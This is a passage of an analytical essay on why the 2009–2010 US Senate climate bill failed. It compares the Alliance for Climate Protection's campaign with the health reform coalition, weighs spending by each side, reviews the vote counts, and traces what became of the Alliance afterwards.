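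Funding 1Sky would have provided local volunteers early but not guaranteed their support for whatever bill Congress produced. The group wanted much deeper emissions cuts than the companies in USCAP would accept. It eventually opposed the last main Senate bill because it would have removed the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate carbon. Volunteers with strong views are the most likely both to attend a meeting and to reject a compromise.

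### What the health care campaign did differently

Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations, campaigned for health reform during the same Congress. Skocpol credits it with a crucial part in passing the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, and argues that climate advocates had nothing like it.

The coalition raised $47 million. Atlantic Philanthropies gave $27 million, other foundations and individual donors gave about $6 million each, and member organisations paid $9 million in dues. (These add up to $48 million, presumably because of rounding.) The coalition's total was about a third of what the Alliance and its lobbying arm spent from 2008 to 2010. It was close to the whole budget of Clean Energy Works, and that similarity makes the other differences between the two easier to see.

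| | Health Care for America Now | Clean Energy Works |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $47 million | up to $50 million |
| Start | first grants in early 2008 | September 2009 |
| Local presence | existing groups, with a plan for all 50 states | about 200 organisers, in 28 states at first |
| Demands | detailed principles that members signed | a general case for a climate and energy bill |
| Result | a law in March 2010 | no Senate vote |

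Atlantic chose this plan over one from FamiliesUSA, a consumer health group that proposed to work in 15 battleground states and leave the content of reform open. Health Care for America Now wanted to be active in the district of almost every Democrat in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform, because they could back down. It listed local unions and community groups in each state and planned contracts that would hold a lead organisation responsible for events there. Each member of its steering committee had to commit two staff and at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash, although smaller groups could pay less.

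The early money gave these groups more than a year to test messages and learn to trust one another before the fight in Congress began. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, more than 70 members of Congress, including then-Senator Obama, had signed the coalition's statement of principles by October 2008. The coalition's organisers could later hold those members to a specific promise, whereas Gingrich had promised the Alliance almost nothing.

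Agreeing on demands also helped the coalition to compromise. Its best-known demand was a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. When it became clear that the Senate would not pass this, the coalition dropped it in the final weeks and kept pressing for the rest of the bill. Many Democrats wanted to retreat by then, because the Republican Scott Brown had won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010 and cost them their sixtieth vote. Local groups in dozens of Democratic districts urged their representatives to pass the bill, and Skocpol believes that Congress would otherwise have backed away.

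The evidence for that belief is weaker than her confidence suggests. Her account of the coalition draws mainly on a book by Richard Kirsch, who led it, and on an evaluation written for Atlantic, which provided more than half of the coalition's funding. People involved in the health legislation, especially in the Senate, dismissed the coalition's efforts when she and a colleague interviewed them. She suspects that House members noticed more.

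### Three advantages that money could not buy

Health reform also had advantages that no organiser could have given the climate bill.

The Democratic Party was already committed to health reform. Every major Democratic candidate in the 2008 primaries had a health plan, and Skocpol acknowledges that the party's own campaigns did much of the early work to build support. Max Baucus, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan for health reform eight days after Obama's election. A year later he cast the only Democratic vote against the climate bill in Boxer's committee. Emissions limits divided Democrats by region, because some represented states that mined or burned a lot of coal.

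Voters could also see what health reform would do for them. More than 30 million uninsured Americans stood to gain coverage, and many others worried about losing theirs. The climate bill's main benefit was a safer climate decades later, while its costs would appear in energy bills. Advocates could have backed a design that gave voters a more immediate benefit. A bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins would have auctioned all the carbon permits and returned an average of about $1,100 a year to a family of four. The large environmental groups saw it as a distraction.

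Finally, the health bill had a way around the filibuster. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass certain budget measures with a simple majority, and Democrats used it for the last changes to health reform after they lost their sixtieth vote. Reid had suggested in March 2009 that he might use reconciliation for the climate bill too. According to Eric Pooley's history, which Bartosiewicz and Miley cite, the heads of Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of it. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee also opposed the idea, so it might have failed anyway.

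These advantages make it unlikely that a climate version of Health Care for America Now would have produced a law. The health campaign mostly had to hold Democrats to a promise, which pressure from local allies is well suited to do. The climate campaign needed the votes of coal-state Democrats and Republicans who had made no such promise. Congressional staff who spoke to Bartosiewicz and Miley doubted that any amount of public support would have changed the result, though they also said politicians rarely take a hard vote unless someone makes them.

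Skocpol's advice on timing and structure is still sound. Starting a year earlier, through groups that already had members in the right places, would have cost no more than starting late with new staff. It would have brought more supporters to the August meetings and made a vote for the bill somewhat easier for wavering Democrats to defend, even if the bill had fallen short of 60 votes.

### How much of the money could ask for a vote

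Tax law made the organisers' job harder. It caps a large charity's lobbying at $1 million a year, and Nisbet gives a lower limit of $250,000 for mobilising the public behind particular legislation. That would pay for about four field organisers if each cost $60,000 a year.

Nisbet estimated that 19 percent of environmental groups' spending on climate and energy in 2009 was free of these limits. For the conservative groups and industry associations that opposed the bill, his report gives two figures, about two-thirds in the summary and 85 percent in the detailed chapter.

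His own tables support 85 percent. Trade associations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which can lobby without a cap, accounted for $218.5 million of the opponents' $259.6 million, and 501(c)(4) groups accounted for another $3.3 million. Two-thirds is roughly the trade associations' share of the opponents' spending on all subjects, including health care and financial regulation, so it isn't comparable to the 19 percent.

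| Climate and energy spending, 2009 | Environmental groups | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $394.7 million | $259.6 million |
| Free of the 501(c)(3) limits | $74.0 million | $221.8 million |
| Share | 19% | 85% |

By this estimate, environmental groups spent about 50 percent more than their opponents overall but had only a third as much money that they could use freely on a bill. The dollar figures are rough because Nisbet had to guess how much of each organisation's budget went to climate and energy, such as 25 percent for the Chamber of Commerce. The unrestricted share of the opponents' spending is more reliable than the totals. It would still have been 83 percent if the Chamber's true figure were 10 percent. Some of the unrestricted money, however, paid for research or general advertising rather than lobbying.

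The limits on lobbying help explain why both climate campaigns were so vague. Tewes said of Clean Energy Works, "We didn't go in and lobby this bill", and said its job was to make senators more comfortable about passing something. Most of its money came from foundations, and private foundations are not allowed to earmark grants for lobbying.

The Alliance could have lobbied more than it did. At $60,000 each, its 71 state directors and regional organisers would have cost about $4.3 million. Its lobbying arm spent more than that in 2009, so it could have paid them all to ask for votes on a named bill. To move more of its budget to that arm, the Alliance would have had to persuade donors to give up a tax deduction.

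The ban on election spending may have mattered even more than the lobbying limits. Bartosiewicz and Miley call it perhaps the most damaging restriction, because the groups could not use most of their money to defend senators who voted yes or defeat those who voted no. Opponents did not face this restriction. Right after the House vote, the Republican Party's House campaign committee began running advertisements against swing-district Democrats who had supported the bill, and undecided senators could see what happened to them.

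## Judging why the Senate bill failed

The climate bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and a month before its defeat one of its sponsors could count only about 50. Several Democrats from states that depended on coal, oil or manufacturing had doubts about it, and no Republican would make up the difference. People who worked on the bill, and scholars who have studied it, disagree about why it failed. Some blame the recession or President Obama, and others blame the environmental groups' strategy. The reason matters for judging the Alliance because a better public campaign could have eased some of these problems but not others.

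### One draft after another

In February 2009, John McCain and Joe Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, were close to unveiling a bipartisan cap-and-trade bill, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. McCain then faced the first tough primary of his Senate career and abandoned the effort, which ended the first attempt at a Senate bill.

Barbara Boxer's environment committee took over. Only two staff members were drafting her bill, while Henry Waxman had a large team in the House. The bill she released in late September would have required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020, more than the House had approved, and it kept the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate carbon, which many Republicans opposed. Boxer skipped the stage at which committee members amend a bill. The Republicans boycotted the vote, and on 5 November the committee approved the bill 11 to 1.

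By then John Kerry was already working on a more centrist bill. On 11 October he and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, announced in The New York Times that they would write it together, and Lieberman soon joined them. They offered Republicans more nuclear power, natural gas and offshore oil drilling in exchange for limits on emissions.

That bargain collapsed in the spring of 2010. On 20 April an explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico caused a huge spill, which made more offshore drilling very hard to defend. Two days later Harry Reid said that the Senate would take up immigration before climate. Bartosiewicz and Miley write that Graham withdrew soon afterwards. WBUR (2010) dates his withdrawal to May and reports that he cited both drilling and immigration.

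Kerry and Lieberman went ahead without Graham and published a 987-page draft, the American Power Act. On 2 June, Obama admitted that he might not have the votes yet but said he intended to find them (Grist, 2010). He met senators for 90 minutes on 29 June. As a last attempt, the sponsors proposed a cap on electric utilities alone. On 22 July, Reid gave up, and Kerry told reporters that the bill did not have one Republican vote.

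Senators had by then considered an emissions cap for the whole economy, a cap for utilities, a carbon tax, and a bill with clean-energy measures but no cap. None could get past a filibuster, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate Democrats forced to accept much slimmer energy bill*.

### Counting to 60

Reporters and sponsors published several counts of likely votes. The trade publication Environment & Energy Daily produced the July and May counts. Global Warming Is Real's *The "60 Vote Climb"* (2009) reprinted the July count, and CleanTechnica's *The Key Votes We Need to Pass the Climate Bill* (2010) includes the May count. The October count comes from The New Republic's *Tallying Up The Climate Bill Fence-Sitters*. Lieberman gave the June figures on CNN, and the Associated Press (2010) reported them.

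| Date | Likely yes | Undecided | Likely no |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 35 | no figure | no figure |
| October 2009 | 43 | 24 | 33 |
| May 2010 | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| June 2010 (Lieberman) | about 50 | about 20 | about 30 |

Lieberman had a reason to sound hopeful, and he was probably including senators who were only leaning his way. Even the most encouraging independent count, from October, left the sponsors no votes to spare. Its 43 likely supporters included two Republicans, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins of Maine. Adding all 17 undecided Democrats would have brought the total to exactly 60, so the sponsors needed another Republican for every one of those Democrats who refused.

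Scott Brown's election in January 2010 then reduced the Democrats and their two independent allies to 59 seats, so the bill needed one Republican vote, plus one more for each Democrat who voted no. The May count put Evan Bayh of Indiana and Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas among the likely opponents, which would have raised the number to three. CleanTechnica, whose predictions were otherwise very hopeful, also thought Mark Pryor of Arkansas and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana were unlikely to vote yes. If all four voted no, the bill would need five Republicans.

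Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, later told a meeting of donors that the environmental groups had promised the president five Republican votes. Lindsey Graham was the only Republican who publicly considered voting for the bill.

In May, 21 of the 31 undecided senators were Democrats. Robert Byrd and Jay Rockefeller represented West Virginia, and Kent Conrad and Byron Dorgan represented North Dakota, two states that got about 90 percent of their electricity from coal. Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Debbie Stabenow and Carl Levin of Michigan worried about factories moving abroad. Mark Begich represented Alaska, where the state government relies largely on oil revenue. The World Resources Institute's *"Gang of 16" Democrats* identified 16 Democrats as the critical swing votes and noted that their states relied on coal for electricity and had generally been hit hard by the recession.

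Reid publicly blamed the Republicans. But The New York Times, in a passage quoted by the blogger Keith Kloor, reported that he clearly lacked enough support in his own party too.

The House vote had obscured some of this weakness. Bartosiewicz and Miley point out that California, New York and Massachusetts supplied 67 votes for Waxman-Markey, almost a third of its total, but had only six senators. The Senate had also rejected caps before. Bills by McCain and Lieberman won 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005, and Lieberman-Warner won 48 in 2008, the most any cap had received there.

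### Cap and tax

Opponents renamed the policy "cap and tax" and called it a "light switch tax". Their best-known figure was a claimed cost of up to $3,100 a year per family.

House Republicans had worked out that figure from a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They took the study's estimate of what the government might earn by selling permits, $366 billion a year, and divided it by about 117 million households. Their mistake was to treat all the permit money as lost. Most families get much of it back if the government sends it to households or uses it to cut other taxes. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, counted the money that would return to households and put the average net cost of the House bill at about $175 per household in 2020. The Republican figure was almost 18 times as high, but to refute it, supporters had to explain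 permit revenue to people who had mostly never heard of the permits.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, bought television, radio and print advertisements warning of job-killing energy taxes, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that supported the bill. Faces of Coal, a coal-industry group, held rallies with signs reading "Coal Keeps the Lights on". Bartosiewicz and Miley report that the fossil fuel industry spent $76.1 million on negative advertising between January and late April 2009, before the bill had left committee.

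Americans for Prosperity, an anti-tax group that the billionaire Koch brothers fund, organised conservatives against the bill. Its activists toured the country with a hot-air balloon to mock what they called global warming alarmism. The group and its affiliated foundation spent $23.7 million on all subjects in 2009, and Nisbet assumes that a tenth of this went to climate and energy. That amount probably understates the group's importance because, as Nisbet notes, opponents could use one rally against big government to attack the climate bill, health reform and taxes, and did not have to build a separate movement for each.

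Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson studied the Tea Party by interviewing activists and counting about 900 local groups. They found that opposition to environmental regulation was a top concern for both local activists and the wealthy organisations that encouraged them. Industry-funded advertising therefore reached people who already had a cause, a local group and meetings to attend.

### Which side spent more

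Nisbet found that environmental groups outspent their opponents in 2009, by $394 million to $259 million. But the opponents spent more on advertising, at $167 million compared with $47.7 million for the Alliance and three other environmental groups.

The advertising gap is smaller than it looks, because the $167 million covers ads on every subject. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent $71 million of it, much of that against health reform. Nisbet assigned a share of each organisation's budget to climate and energy, such as half for the petroleum institute. If the same shares applied to advertising, the total would fall to about $79 million. Nisbet's $47.7 million for the other side also leaves out most of what Clean Energy Works spent, which may have been as much as $30 million over the coalition's lifetime.

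These adjustments almost close the gap, but $79 million for the whole year is hard to reconcile with the $76.1 million that Bartosiewicz and Miley report for less than four months. Their figure covers the whole fossil fuel industry, while Nisbet's list contains only associations and think tanks. He had no 2009 advertising figures for individual oil companies. ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron spent about $46 million between them in the first ten months of 2010, though much oil-company advertising promoted the companies' image without mentioning the bill. Opponents probably advertised more, but not three and a half times as much.

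About $78 million of the environmental groups' $394 million comes from assuming that conservation organisations, such as the Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund, spent a tenth of their budgets on climate and energy. Without that money, environmental groups would still be ahead, at roughly $317 million. Leaving companies out of the opponents' total matters more, because an oil company can hire its own lobbyists without giving money to a trade association.

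The sociologist Robert Brulle looked only at lobbying and reached a very different result. His 2018 study found that fossil fuel, transport and utility companies spent far more on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016 than environmental groups and renewable energy companies did (summarised in Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Bartosiewicz and Miley likewise describe the environmental groups as "vastly outspent".

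Nisbet answers that many large companies lobbied on the environmentalists' side. By his count, supporters of cap-and-trade spent $229 million on lobbying in 2009 and prominent opponents spent $272 million. These totals, too, cover lobbying on every subject, and his list of supporters includes every corporate member of USCAP. Two of those members, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar, came out against the House bill in June 2009. Counting them as opponents changes the totals to about $209 million for supporters and $293 million for opponents. But the opponents' total includes $144 million from the Chamber, which inflated its figure by counting some of its advertising as lobbying.

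A shortage of money is not enough to explain why the Senate bill's supporters lost. Nisbet cites a study of nearly 100 policy disputes, in which the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with fewer resources was no more likely to lose. Interest groups that supported the bill also donated about five times as much to senators' campaigns as groups that opposed it, $6.4 million against $1.2 million.

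### What share prices suggest about lobbying

Budget totals cannot show whether the money changed the outcome. The environmental economists Meng and Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying by companies for and against the bill, taken together, reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

They first had to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. A company's public statements may not be honest, so they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass. If a contract that pays one dollar on passage sells for 40 cents, bettors collectively think the chance is about 40 percent.

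Suppose the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents, and on the same day an oil company's shares fall by 1 percent relative to the rest of the stock market. A rise of 10 percentage points in the bill's chances has cost the company 1 percent of its value. Going from no chance to certainty would then cost it about 10 percent:

−1% ÷ 0.10 = −10%

Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's prices prove little, and the method relies on a pattern over time. *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, an earlier paper by Meng, used this method to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of all listed companies by $150 billion.

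Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss from the bill with what it had spent lobbying on it. Meng writes in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million, about 14 percent of all recorded federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford were among the expected losers. General Electric, an expected winner, was one of the largest spenders.

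Finally, the economists modelled companies competing to raise or lower the bill's chances, each weighing the cost of more lobbying against what it stood to gain or lose. The two sides spent similar amounts, but the model fits the data best if lobbying by the companies that stood to lose was more effective. The economists suggest these companies may have been better organised or better informed, but could not test either explanation. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* adds that extra spending brought diminishing returns for both sides.

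Lobbying lowered the bill's estimated chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Earlier research had calculated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage, using the Obama administration's estimate of the harm from each ton of carbon. Multiplying that amount by the 13-point drop gives the study's figure of about $60 billion in expected damage due to lobbying.

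The result depends on several assumptions:

- Bettors judged the bill's chances reasonably well. A 42 percent chance seems generous for a bill that had 37 likely votes in May 2010.
- Share prices moved with the bill's prospects and not with other news that arrived at the same time.
- Companies that expected to lose lobbied against the bill, and companies that expected to gain lobbied for it.
- The bill would have cut emissions as much as forecast, and later Congresses would have kept it.

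The third assumption is the most doubtful. Nisbet counts Walmart and Ford among the bill's supporters, but they are losers by the share-price method. A company can support a bill in public while its lobbyists try to weaken it, in which case the share prices are the better guide. But a company that expects a law to pass may lobby sincerely for a version it can accept. Lobbying records show how much a company spent on a bill but not what its lobbyists asked for.

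The study covers lobbying, not advertising, so it provides no direct evidence about the We campaign. Even if it is exactly right, the bill would still have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any corporate lobbying.

Meng and Rode recommend giving more free permits to the companies most likely to fight a bill. Meng's earlier paper gives the idea some support, as it found that stocks in industries entitled to free permits did better. But the free permits also turned Greenpeace and many activists against Waxman-Markey, so a sponsor who follows this advice may lose volunteers while winning over companies.

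### The recession and the president

Environmentalists in Washington gave Skocpol two explanations for the defeat, that the recession had made a climate law impossible and that the bill would have passed if Obama had led. She points out that these contradict each other, because a president cannot rescue a bill that has no chance.

The recession hurt the bill's chances. The economy was shrinking at an annual rate of 8.9 percent at the end of 2008, and unemployment was around 9 percent when the House voted. USCAP's corporate members became less willing to take on new costs. Nikki Roy of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change told Bartosiewicz and Miley that hardly any major environmental law has passed in bad economic times.

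But the House passed Waxman-Markey during the recession, and Congress passed health reform while unemployment was still high. The downturn probably hurt the Senate bill mainly in certain states. Senators from Michigan and Ohio had more reason to fear higher energy costs when local factories were already closing, and the sponsors needed votes from both states.

Critics of Obama point first to his decision, in his first week in office, to make health care his main reform. That autumn Emanuel told environmental leaders that the climate bill's prospects would depend on the outcome of the health care effort. Fred Krupp, the president of the Environmental Defense Fund, said the groups had "begged" the White House for even a one-page outline of what it wanted. They instead got a page of communication advice, which told them to talk about jobs and the economy and not about the climate. After Reid's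 announcement, a New York Times editorial quoted by Columbia Journalism Review said the president had "essentially disappeared" from the fight despite the opportunity created by the oil spill.

Delay hurt the bill's chances. Boxer postponed her bill in July 2009, partly because health care came first, and by the time the Senate was ready to take up climate, Scott Brown had won the seat that had given Democrats their sixtieth vote.

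However, the bill didn't have enough votes even while the Democrats still held that seat. In July 2009, just after the House vote, only 35 senators were likely to vote for it. Taking up climate before health reform would have made the same coal-state Democrats face the same decision sooner, and the president might have lost health reform as well. Joseph Aldy, who worked on energy in the White House, said Waxman's staff and the environmental groups had themselves asked the White House not to make a lot of noise about its disagreements with the House bill.

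According to Coal Age, White House officials blamed the groups, saying they had spent $100 million without winning over one Republican. Each side had a reason to blame the other. Stronger leadership from Obama might have won over a few Democrats, as his calls to House members probably did in June 2009. He probably had little to offer Republicans whose voters were rewarding them for opposing him.

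### Sixty votes and the Republican retreat

Skocpol calls the defeat "quite unsurprising" in one respect, because the Senate's rules required 60 votes and Democrats were divided by region. This explanation fits the vote counts best. It also accounts for the failures of Senate climate bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008, when there was no deep recession, no Tea Party and no president busy with health care.

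If the Senate had needed only a simple majority, Lieberman's 50 votes and the vice president's tie-breaking vote would have been just enough. Some of those 50 senators might have been more cautious if their votes could have passed the bill, so a majority was not certain. In August 2022, Senate Democrats passed a major climate law with no Republican votes. It relied on subsidies for clean energy, according to the History News Network, which made it easier for Democrats from energy-producing states to accept than a cap would have been. Both the voting rule and the policy's design therefore seem to have mattered.

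The 60-vote rule does not explain why the sponsors ended up with no Republican support. McCain had written three climate bills. Snowe and Collins were on the list of likely supporters in October 2009 but were back among the undecided by May 2010. Skocpol argues that the opponents' strength came from their hold over Republican politicians, who feared primary challengers on the right, rather than from persuading voters in the middle.

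McCain's retreat supports her argument, although it came in early 2009, before the Tea Party's summer protests. Graham's retreat is less clear evidence. The reasons he gave were drilling and immigration, and Reid's change of schedule would have annoyed even a partner who faced no pressure from the right. He may also have been looking for a way out. Fear of a primary also can't easily explain senators such as George Voinovich of Ohio and Judd Gregg of New Hampshire, who were retiring. They may simply have disliked the bill.

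### The insiders' bargain

Skocpol, like Bartosiewicz and Miley, thinks the environmental groups also made a mistake by treating a climate law as something to negotiate with companies and legislators, and involving the public late. Chris Miller, Reid's energy adviser, said he had urged the groups to recruit state attorneys general and other local officials who could defend the bill at home. They did not, and Reid, who faced a hard race for re-election in Nevada, had little reason to force a vote he expected to lose.

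The negotiations did not even keep all the companies in USCAP. ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar, which had already opposed Waxman-Markey, left in February 2010 along with BP. Michael Parr of DuPont, which stayed, said the bill had grown so complicated that the company could no longer work out what it would cost.

In the groups' defence, Waxman found a majority in the House by bargaining. Bargaining had also produced the groups' last big success in Congress, the 1990 law on acid rain. And the Senate staff who doubted that public support would have changed the result were closer to the undecided senators than any of the critics were.

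A related argument is that the groups chose a policy with little appeal. The Waxman-Markey bill was more than 1,400 pages long, compared with 39 for Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins's plan to return permit money to households. In one poll, three-quarters of Americans and 71 percent of Republicans liked that idea. Congressional and White House staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Bayh, Stabenow, Claire McCaskill of Missouri and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania might have come to support the plan.

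Those names make this the most specific explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The respondents had not yet heard opponents attack the plan, and the slogan "cap and tax" would have worked against it too. Utilities never supported it, and Collins was its only prominent Republican backer. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported the Cantwell approach, also commissioned the two critical histories. Bartosiewicz and Miley disclose this and say they had full editorial freedom, but their verdict on this point still warrants more caution than their chronology.

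The bill began well short of 60 votes because of the Senate's rules and the Democrats' regional divisions, and its sponsors could not close the gap because Republicans retreated. The recession and the crowded calendar made both problems worse. A different strategy by the groups or a different bill design might have gained a handful of votes, but that would have been enough only if the sponsors had already been that close to 60.

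### What a better campaign could have changed

If the Alliance had raised the full $300 million and spent the additional $154.5 million well, it could have put $60 million into 12 states with undecided senators, or $5 million per state. At $60,000 a person, each state could have had 40 organisers for a year and $2.6 million for local advertising. The Alliance actually had two or three organisers per state in the spring of 2009.

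How much this would have achieved depends on why each senator hesitated. The table's last column is a judgement based on the obstacles described in the vote counts and histories.

| Senators | Main obstacle | What a better campaign could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Brown (Ohio), Stabenow and Levin (Michigan) | Fear of losing factory jobs | Quite a lot, if local unions and employers had defended the bill |
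| Byrd and Rockefeller (West Virginia), Conrad (North Dakota) | Dependence on coal | A little |
| Baucus (Montana) | Coal; he had already voted no in committee | A little |
| Landrieu (Louisiana), Begich (Alaska) | Dependence on oil | A little |
| Dorgan (North Dakota), Bayh (Indiana) | Coal; both were retiring | Very little, since they would not face voters again |
| Cantwell (Washington) | Distrust of Wall Street trading in permits | Almost nothing without a change to the bill |
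| Snowe and Collins (Maine) | Pressure from their party; Collins had her own bill | Something, if started before the autumn of 2009 |
| Graham (South Carolina) | Drilling terms and Reid's schedule | Almost nothing |
| McCain (Arizona) | A primary challenge from the right | Very little, and support from Gore might have hurt him |

The senators a campaign could most easily have helped were mostly those most likely to vote yes in the end. Brown, Stabenow and Levin needed voters at home to support a yes vote. A campaign could have done less to win over Byrd and Rockefeller, whose votes depended more on the bill's terms and their state's economy.

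A rough calculation shows how hard it was to pass the bill. If 47 of the 59 Democrats and independents were certain to vote yes, the bill needed 13 more votes to reach 60. If the other 12 each had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, four Republicans each had a 20 percent chance, and all 16 decided independently, the bill had about a 0.6 percent chance of getting those votes. A better campaign that raised each of the 16 senators' chances by ten percentage points would have raised the bill's chance to about 5 percent.

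Senators do not decide independently. Many would have waited to see whether others would join, so the true chance of success was probably higher than 0.6 percent without the campaign and higher than 5 percent with it. A ten-point gain for every senator is also a very optimistic assumption. But the general result likely holds. A much better campaign would have made the bill several times more likely to pass, but the bill would probably still have failed.

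The spending could still have been worthwhile. If the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage, each percentage point added to its chance of passing was worth $4.67 billion, before subtracting the cost of cutting emissions. The additional $154.5 million would have paid for itself by raising that chance by about a thirtieth of a percentage point. Even if the damage estimate is far too high, the money would have been well spent, provided that the campaign made the bill more likely to pass at all.

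### Failing to prevent a defeat and causing one

The Alliance did not save the bill, and some critics suggest that the group helped kill it. To show that, they would need to identify senators who would have voted for the bill if the Alliance had never existed.

Gore's $300 million announcement probably helped the coal coalition raise money, but the coal companies had many other reasons to fight the bill. His prominence may also have put off some Republicans, though by 2009 they had Obama and Pelosi to oppose, and nobody has named a senator who turned against the bill because of Gore. The most serious criticism is that donors who gave to the Alliance might otherwise have paid for local organising that would have done more good. The Alliance and its lobbying arm spent nearly 30 times what the grassroots coalition 1Sky took in over a similar period. But climate funders showed little interest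 in grassroots work, so it is far from clear that the money would have gone to it.

Even if all three effects were real, they would have to have lost the bill at least ten votes to explain the gap between Lieberman's count and 60. A better-supported criticism is that the Alliance had almost stopped advertising by 2010, when Kerry and Lieberman were still looking for votes.

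## Judging the longer-run return after 2010

The best defence of the Alliance is that July 2010 was too early to judge it. In September 2026 Gore compared climate work to the civil rights, anti-apartheid and women's equality movements, whose supporters kept going through periods of despair (Borenstein, 2026, *Former VP Al Gore*). A campaign that loses its first big vote may leave behind people and organisations that help win a later one. Congress did pass a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022.

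This defence works only if something the Alliance paid for lasted twelve years and then helped pass that law. Changed opinions are the least likely to have done so. Even if the advertisements had raised concern by two points in 2010, at least half a point would remain in 2022 only if the gain took at least six years to halve. In the Texas test, the effect of television advertisements soon disappeared. Trained volunteers, a mailing list, experienced staff and a political party's commitment could all last longer.

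### What survived of the Alliance

The field operation did not last. At its peak in 2009 the Alliance had more than 300 employees and 40 field offices in 28 states, according to BuzzFeed reporting that Political Wire quoted. By September 2013 it had just over 30 staff, had no field offices and had stopped lobbying. Clean Energy Works, the coalition that had fielded 200 organisers for the Senate bill, planned to wind down in the autumn of 2010, Samuelsohn reported. Volunteers who wanted to stay active had to find another group.

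The Alliance continued as an organisation. It merged in March 2010 with The Climate Project, Gore's group that trained slideshow presenters, and became the Climate Reality Project in July 2011. In a statement from the Climate Reality Project (2014), Maggie Fox, who stayed on as chief executive, said that the "climate denial industry was winning the broader cultural battle". Gore also changed the message. Repower America had focused mainly on jobs and clean energy, but in 2011 he told Grist that leaving out the climate weakened the case, because opponents could turn arguments about national security into arguments for more coal and shale.

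Training speakers became the group's main work. The Climate Project had trained 2,600 people by May 2009, according to Grist, and the merged group counted 6,000 in 100 countries by January 2014. It also ran a yearly webcast, "24 Hours of Reality", which it said had more than 20 million views worldwide in 2013. Speakers outside the United States may do a lot of good, but they can't put pressure on US senators.

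The mailing list is harder to follow. The Alliance had 2.5 million members at the end of 2009. The Climate Reality Project claimed more than 5 million members and supporters in 2011 and has more recently described a global network of 3.5 million. These totals probably count different things. The group was still sending newsletters in 2024, but it has not published how many people who joined in 2008 still read them.

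The Climate Reality Project's income fell to $6.1 million in 2013, then recovered to $23.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Its lobbying arm, which had almost no money in 2011, took in $2.96 million in 2024. From 2011 through 2021, the charity spent about $174 million, more than the 2008 to 2010 campaign had cost. Any estimate of the return that credits the project with part of the 2022 law should include this later spending as well as the campaign's cost.

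### What climate funders did next

The Alliance might also have had a lasting effect if donors had learned from its experience. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, examined 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 large foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. The table shows some of the grants' purposes, combining related categories from his data.

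| Purpose | Amount | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | $151.5 million | 27.2% |
| Organising and activism (part of the line above) | $43.5 million | 7.8% |
| Promoting renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25.2% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12.5% |
| Engaging conservatives (part of the first line) | $2.0 million | 0.4% |
| Promoting a carbon tax or cap-and-trade | $0.7 million | 0.1% |

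Funders had almost entirely abandoned the policy that failed in 2010. They spent more on organising than before, but mostly through large national groups. Of the $23.3 million for organising specifically about climate change, $10 million went to the Nature Conservancy and about $8 million to the Partnership Project, which ran a joint campaign for the big environmental organisations. All other groups shared the remaining $5 million or so over five years.

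Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of all the money, but his table shows them receiving $230.4 million, or 41 percent. He had earlier counted 25 groups receiving more than half between 2008 and 2011. The money may have become somewhat less concentrated, but the two studies cover different sets of foundations, and several foundations' records for 2011 to 2015 are incomplete.

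The Alliance was the second-largest recipient, after the Sierra Club. All $20 million it received in grants came from the Skoll Global Threats Fund, a foundation that specialised in climate communication. That equaled about 40 percent of the Alliance's income from 2011 through 2014, so its survival after the defeat depended heavily on one donor.

In *Rethinking US climate advocacy* (2013), Amy Luers, who directed climate funding at Skoll, criticized how climate groups had been working. She and her colleagues had interviewed more than 40 advocates, along with foundation staff and academics. She compared climate groups to lake managers who watch the water's clarity, which can change after one storm, and neglect the soil erosion and nutrients that eventually cause algal blooms. Public opinion was like water clarity, she argued, because it moves with the weather and the economy. She wanted advocates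 to spend more time building shared values and a political base among particular groups of people.

Her argument supports judging campaigns over a longer period, but it applies less well to the Alliance because the Alliance used its advertisements mainly to try to change public opinion, which she put among the things that change quickly.

Luers also found that the climate movement had no systematic way to evaluate its campaigns. The foundations in Nisbet's study gave $3.5 million for research on climate opinion and communication, about 2 percent of their total giving for communication and mobilisation. Some larger grants may also have funded research.

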